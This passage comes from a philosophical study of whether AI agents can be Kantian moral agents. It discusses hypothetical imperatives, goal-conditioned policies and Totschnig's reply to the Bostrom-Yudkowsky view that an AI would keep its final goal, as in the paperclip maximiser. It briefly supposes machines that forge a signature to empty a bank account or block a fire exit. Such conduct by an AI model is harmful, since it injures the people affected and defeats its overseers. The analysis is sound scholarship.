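Korsgaard's account makes it hard to say that a machine follows *only* hypothetical imperatives. If the instrumental principle applies to the machine, it applies whatever the machine's goals are, so the machine is subject to a principle that isn't hypothetical. If the principle doesn't apply, the machine does what leads to its goal as a thermostat does what keeps a room warm, and no imperative applies to it. Korsgaard makes the corresponding points about Kant's most rational being, and extending them to machines is an inference.

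The corridor program seems to follow no imperative. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dieter Schönecker quotes Kant's remark that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act in accordance with its representation of laws. The program's table works in accordance with the rule "if the goal is cell 5, move right", as a stone falls in accordance with the law of gravity. Franz has a similar doubt about calling machines heteronomous, his own label. Kant's readers have long debated whether pursuing a hypothetical imperative is a free choice. If it is, a machine that doesn't choose freely may not even be heteronomous, so Franz suggests using the label only in a derivative sense, for machines as tools of beings that set ends.

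This suggestion fits the corridor program, and would fit it equally well if the program sampled its own goals. It is less clear whether it fits a language-model agent. If such an agent writes that it must sell its old stocks to maximise profit, it has stated the rule, but it may or may not then sell them.

On other accounts, a machine could be subject to hypothetical imperatives alone. Kant's footnote allows for such a being, and the description also fits Hill's classification. If machines could have the right kind of commitments and beliefs, Wallace's explanation of the instrumental principle would apply to them too, without making them subject to a moral law.

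These accounts differ more over which agents to call self-legislating than over whether choosing their own goals makes them self-legislating. Suppose Korsgaard is right and an investment agent does will a high profit. Then whatever follows from having a will applies to it, including morality if she can show why a law for oneself must be a law for everyone. But this would be equally true if the agent's employer had assigned the goal. Even on her view, self-legislation depends on whether an agent wills its ends, and a program could select its own goals without willing any of them.

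### The moral law as a goal

One might try to solve the problem by setting g to a better goal, "act only on principles everyone could adopt". A program could probably pursue something like this. Schönecker, who denies that machines can have practical reason, grants that a machine could run a version of Kant's test. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) proposes using the formula of universal law to guide AI systems, but accepts that they are not moral agents in Kant's sense.

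The test is harder to apply than it looks. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, describe a self-driving ambulance whose designers want it to use its siren for patients who are not in danger, to save time. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would ignore sirens and no time would be saved, so the policy fails the test. But the designers could write a separate instruction for each pair of places and each hour of the day, and each would apply so rarely that it would pass. Hooker and Kim conclude that one must test the general reason behind the instructions, so whoever runs the test must be able to identify that reason.

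Kant thought that no rule could fully supply this ability. A rule for applying rules would need another rule for its own application, so at some point one has to use judgment. Schönecker considers the argument that computers therefore can't have practical reason, since they have only rules. He decides not to defend it, because what feels like intuitive judgment may be a quick, unconscious weighing that follows rules. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do the equivalent of judgment by picking out morally relevant facts.

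Suppose a program correctly reasons that lying conflicts with its goal g, and so refuses to lie. The imperative is still "given g, do not lie", so the prohibition lapses if someone removes the goal. The same is true of a man who is honest only because he made it his New Year's resolution. Once he gives up the resolution, nothing he still wills requires him not to lie.

Adding more goals does not make an agent self-legislating, for a reason like the one in Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise. Suppose the designers add the goal of never giving up g. This affects the program only if it already takes the means to its goals, and someone could delete both goals at once. If g competes with a goal of making money, the designers could add another goal of always putting g first, but it would have only the weight they gave it. Kant's law is supposed to govern which ends an agent pursues,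 and adding a goal to the list of ends does not give that goal this role.

The regress is less damaging here than it was for the instrumental principle. This program does take the means to its goal, so the goal will guide its actions for as long as it is in place.

Engineers could avoid the regress by building the test into the way the program adopts goals, so that it can't act on a goal that fails. Changing g would then leave the test in place. Manna and Nath would object that any version of the categorical imperative that a computer can use becomes hypothetical, because the code must consist of commands to perform actions that achieve some set of goals. But an if-then rule is hypothetical in Kant's sense only when it applies because of an end that the agent wills. "If you have made a promise, keep it" applies because of the promise, not an end. Hooker and Kim think that all decisions based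 on reasons have an if-then form, in people as well as machines.

A machine could therefore have a rule that resembles Kant's law in content and applies whatever the machine's goals are. As with cell 2, this leaves open whether the rule would be the machine's own.

### Machines that change their final goals

Totschnig considers a machine that changes its highest goal because it sees reason to. He is replying to a common view, shared by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a rational agent would never do this. On this view, an agent judges every action by its final goal, and giving up that goal makes it less likely to be achieved. So an AI whose final goal was to make as many paper clips as possible would keep that goal however intelligent it became. People do change direction in life, as when someone leaves politics to look after a family, but defenders of this view say that evolution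 has left us with a muddle of motives and no truly final goal.

The debate about means and ends suggests a reply, though this is an inference, not Totschnig's own argument. Giving up a goal is usually a bad means to achieving it, but on Broome's account someone who gives up a goal can be just as coherent as someone who takes the means to it. An AI that gave up the goal of making paper clips would therefore not be incoherent. Defenders of the common view can still ask why the AI would give up this goal if all its reasons come from it.

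Totschnig tries to show that it would have other reasons. He starts from the point that what a goal means depends on what the agent believes about the world. Following Steve Petersen, he asks whether something shaped like a paper clip would still count as one after the machine had used up all the paper and all the people to make more. Similarly, an agent told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide whether the task was impossible or whether the people who set it would have meant something else had they known modern chemistry. Totschnig thinks that an agent which reinterprets its goal like this is, for practical purposes, determining its own goal. This seems to stretch the idea of autonomy. A man who has vowed to protect all the fish in a bay, and then learns that dolphins are mammals, has fewer animals to protect, but he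 hasn't given himself a new law.

Totschnig considers his next argument incontrovertible. A general AI, with an understanding of the world as broad as ours, would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. This is close to Korsgaard's view that a person needs a reason for her ends, and it faces the same objections. The AI's ultimate goal might be a brute fact, as Hubin thinks ultimate values are. Or the AI might conclude that it ought to do something else and go on making paper clips anyway, like Wallace's woman who keeps looking for rum. Totschnig makes a good case that a machine could change its final goal, but not for his conclusion that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded.

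An agent that changed its goals for reasons would be more than a sampling program, because it would be applying a standard other than its current goal. But it might not be self-legislating in Kant's sense. Totschnig borrows Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law, yet one of his examples is an agent that decides to devote itself to acquiring knowledge. Acquiring knowledge is an end, and the imperatives that depend on it would lapse if the agent gave it up.

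The result also depends on where values come from. Totschnig mentions four possible sources (the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is correct. If values come from the agent's own reason, as on the Kantian view, the AI might arrive at a law that applies whatever its ends are. If they come from its subjective will, it would merely acquire another end. So revising goals for reasons leads to self-legislation only if reason itself supplies such a law, and Korsgaard's derivation doesn't prove that it does.

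### Freedom and the causes of our ends

Published arguments that machines can't be Kantian moral agents often depend less on the machines' goals than on how the machines work. According to Manna and Nath, a moral agent must be free to choose against its inclinations, and this freedom lies outside the chain of natural causes. They think AI systems can't go beyond their programming, so at best they act as duty requires without acting from duty, like Kant's merchant who charges everyone the same fair price because it is good for business. Sanwoolu similarly argues that even a system with probabilistic outputs gets its law from external programming. If banking software overpays a customer, the mistake may have moral consequences, but we don't blame the software.

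The argument from programming may also imply that people aren't self-legislating, because their ends have causes too. A woman may be honest because her grandmother brought her up to be. Hooker (2018), in an earlier version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, thinks designers can decide in advance which reasons a machine will act on without making it any less autonomous, since "nature and society do the same to us". Manna and Nath can answer that people also have a freedom that machines lack. But Kant thought that we can't observe this freedom in ourselves, so we can't establish by observation that only people have it.

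The argument from the form of instructions doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on any claim about causes. It would apply just as well to a person who had only hypothetical imperatives, however she came by her ends. But almost anyone can be made to fit the formula. Given a woman's desires and her situation, a good enough model could predict how likely she was to do each thing, and one could write the result as π(a | s, g). This would not show that she was unable to recognise that she mustn't cheat whatever she wanted. Likewise, describing a machine as a goal-conditioned policy doesn't show that only goals could ever guide it. We can check this for the corridor program by reading all ten entries in its table and seeing that there is nothing else, but a large neural network has no such table.

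### Feelings and coherent reasons

Schönecker thinks it obvious that computers lack Kantian freedom, but he gives a different argument based on feelings. We know through reason what the moral law requires, but on his reading of Kant, beings with contrary inclinations need a feeling of respect to recognise that the law binds them. Computers have no feelings, so they can't recognise this. To show that feelings involve more than the right physical or functional states, he uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.

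Schönecker discusses two problems with the argument. The first is that a holy will has no contrary inclinations and so needs no feeling of respect, and a machine without inclinations might seem more like a holy will than like a human being. He answers that a holy will is still a will, and that computers have none because their states are not about anything. But then the argument depends on whether machines can will, and the point about feelings matters only for a machine with contrary inclinations. The second problem is that computers might be able to have feelings. He grants that they could if minds evolved from matter, but considers it very unlikely because computers are so primitive compared with brains. That judgment is about existing computers, and it leaves open whether people could build ones that have feelings.

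Hooker and Kim defend the opposite position, that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. They count behaviour as action only if one can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by its physical causes. A hiccup isn't an action, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent, and they think ethical principles state what coherence requires. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. Hooker and Kim argue that by acting on this reason he adopts lying for convenience as a policy for everyone, but if everyone followed it, nobody would believe the lies. His reason is therefore incoherent and can't explain what he does. They conclude that no unethical behaviour is autonomous action.

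Hooker gives the example of a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and its mechanic has advised it to avoid water. If the owner can regularly talk to the robot like this, Hooker thinks it is reasonable to regard it as an agent, even if the owner could predict everything it does from its program. He adds that designers can give such a machine any ethical goals they like. On this view, choosing one's own goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy.

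The view implies, surprisingly, that a swindler's conduct is like a hiccup, even if he has spent months planning it. Hooker accepts something close to this. He thinks we should drop the idea that people are in any strong sense responsible for what they do, and treat punishment as an incentive. It seems better to say, as the discussion of Howard suggested, that someone can act intentionally and still act badly.

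The step from one agent's reason to a policy for everyone is also doubtful. A chess player grants that her opponent has as good a reason to win as she does, but she doesn't want him to win. The vineyard owner could grant that other growers have the same reason to cheat departing buyers and still hope that they won't. Accepting that a reason applies to others is different from choosing that they act on it. Hooker and Kim need the first to commit an agent to the second, and Korsgaard needs a similar claim to get from autonomy to morality. If they could establish this, it would apply to machines and people alike.

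### If Broome or Kolodny is right

Broome and Kolodny developed their views about people. Extending those views to machines is an inference, and it matters only if some machines have intentions and beliefs.

On Broome's account, rationality would require a machine like this to be means-end coherent, whatever its goal and whether its designers or the machine itself chose it. The ability to choose would still give the machine more ways to comply. If its goal stays fixed until the run ends, it is like the smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke, and it can become coherent only by taking the means or by ceasing to believe that they are necessary. A machine that can drop its goals could also become coherent that way. For example, if it had agreed to empty someone's bank account and then learned that it must forge a signature, it could give up the job.

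But it would be equally coherent if it forged the signature. Like Kant's law, Broome's requirement applies whatever one's ends are, but it doesn't rule out any end. Broome also doesn't claim to have shown that it gives anyone a reason. On his account, then, a machine could be fully rational about means and ends and still have no law of the kind Kant had in mind.

If Kolodny's later doubts are right, a machine that fails to take the means to its goal isn't at fault merely for being incoherent. Having a goal wouldn't give it a reason either. A warehouse robot with the goal of stacking boxes against a fire exit has no reason to put them there, whether a supervisor or the robot's own sampling rule set the goal.

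On Kolodny's transparency account, calling someone irrational reminds him of his own view of his reasons, and the corridor program has no such view. An agent that could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, as Totschnig imagines, could have one. It might conclude that it ought to abandon a goal and then not form the intention to abandon it, which is the sort of failure Kolodny's narrow requirements concern. Such an agent need not have chosen the goal. A clerk can ask whether there is any reason to do the tasks his employer assigns, whereas a program that samples goals by learning progress can draw thousands without judging whether they are worth pursuing.
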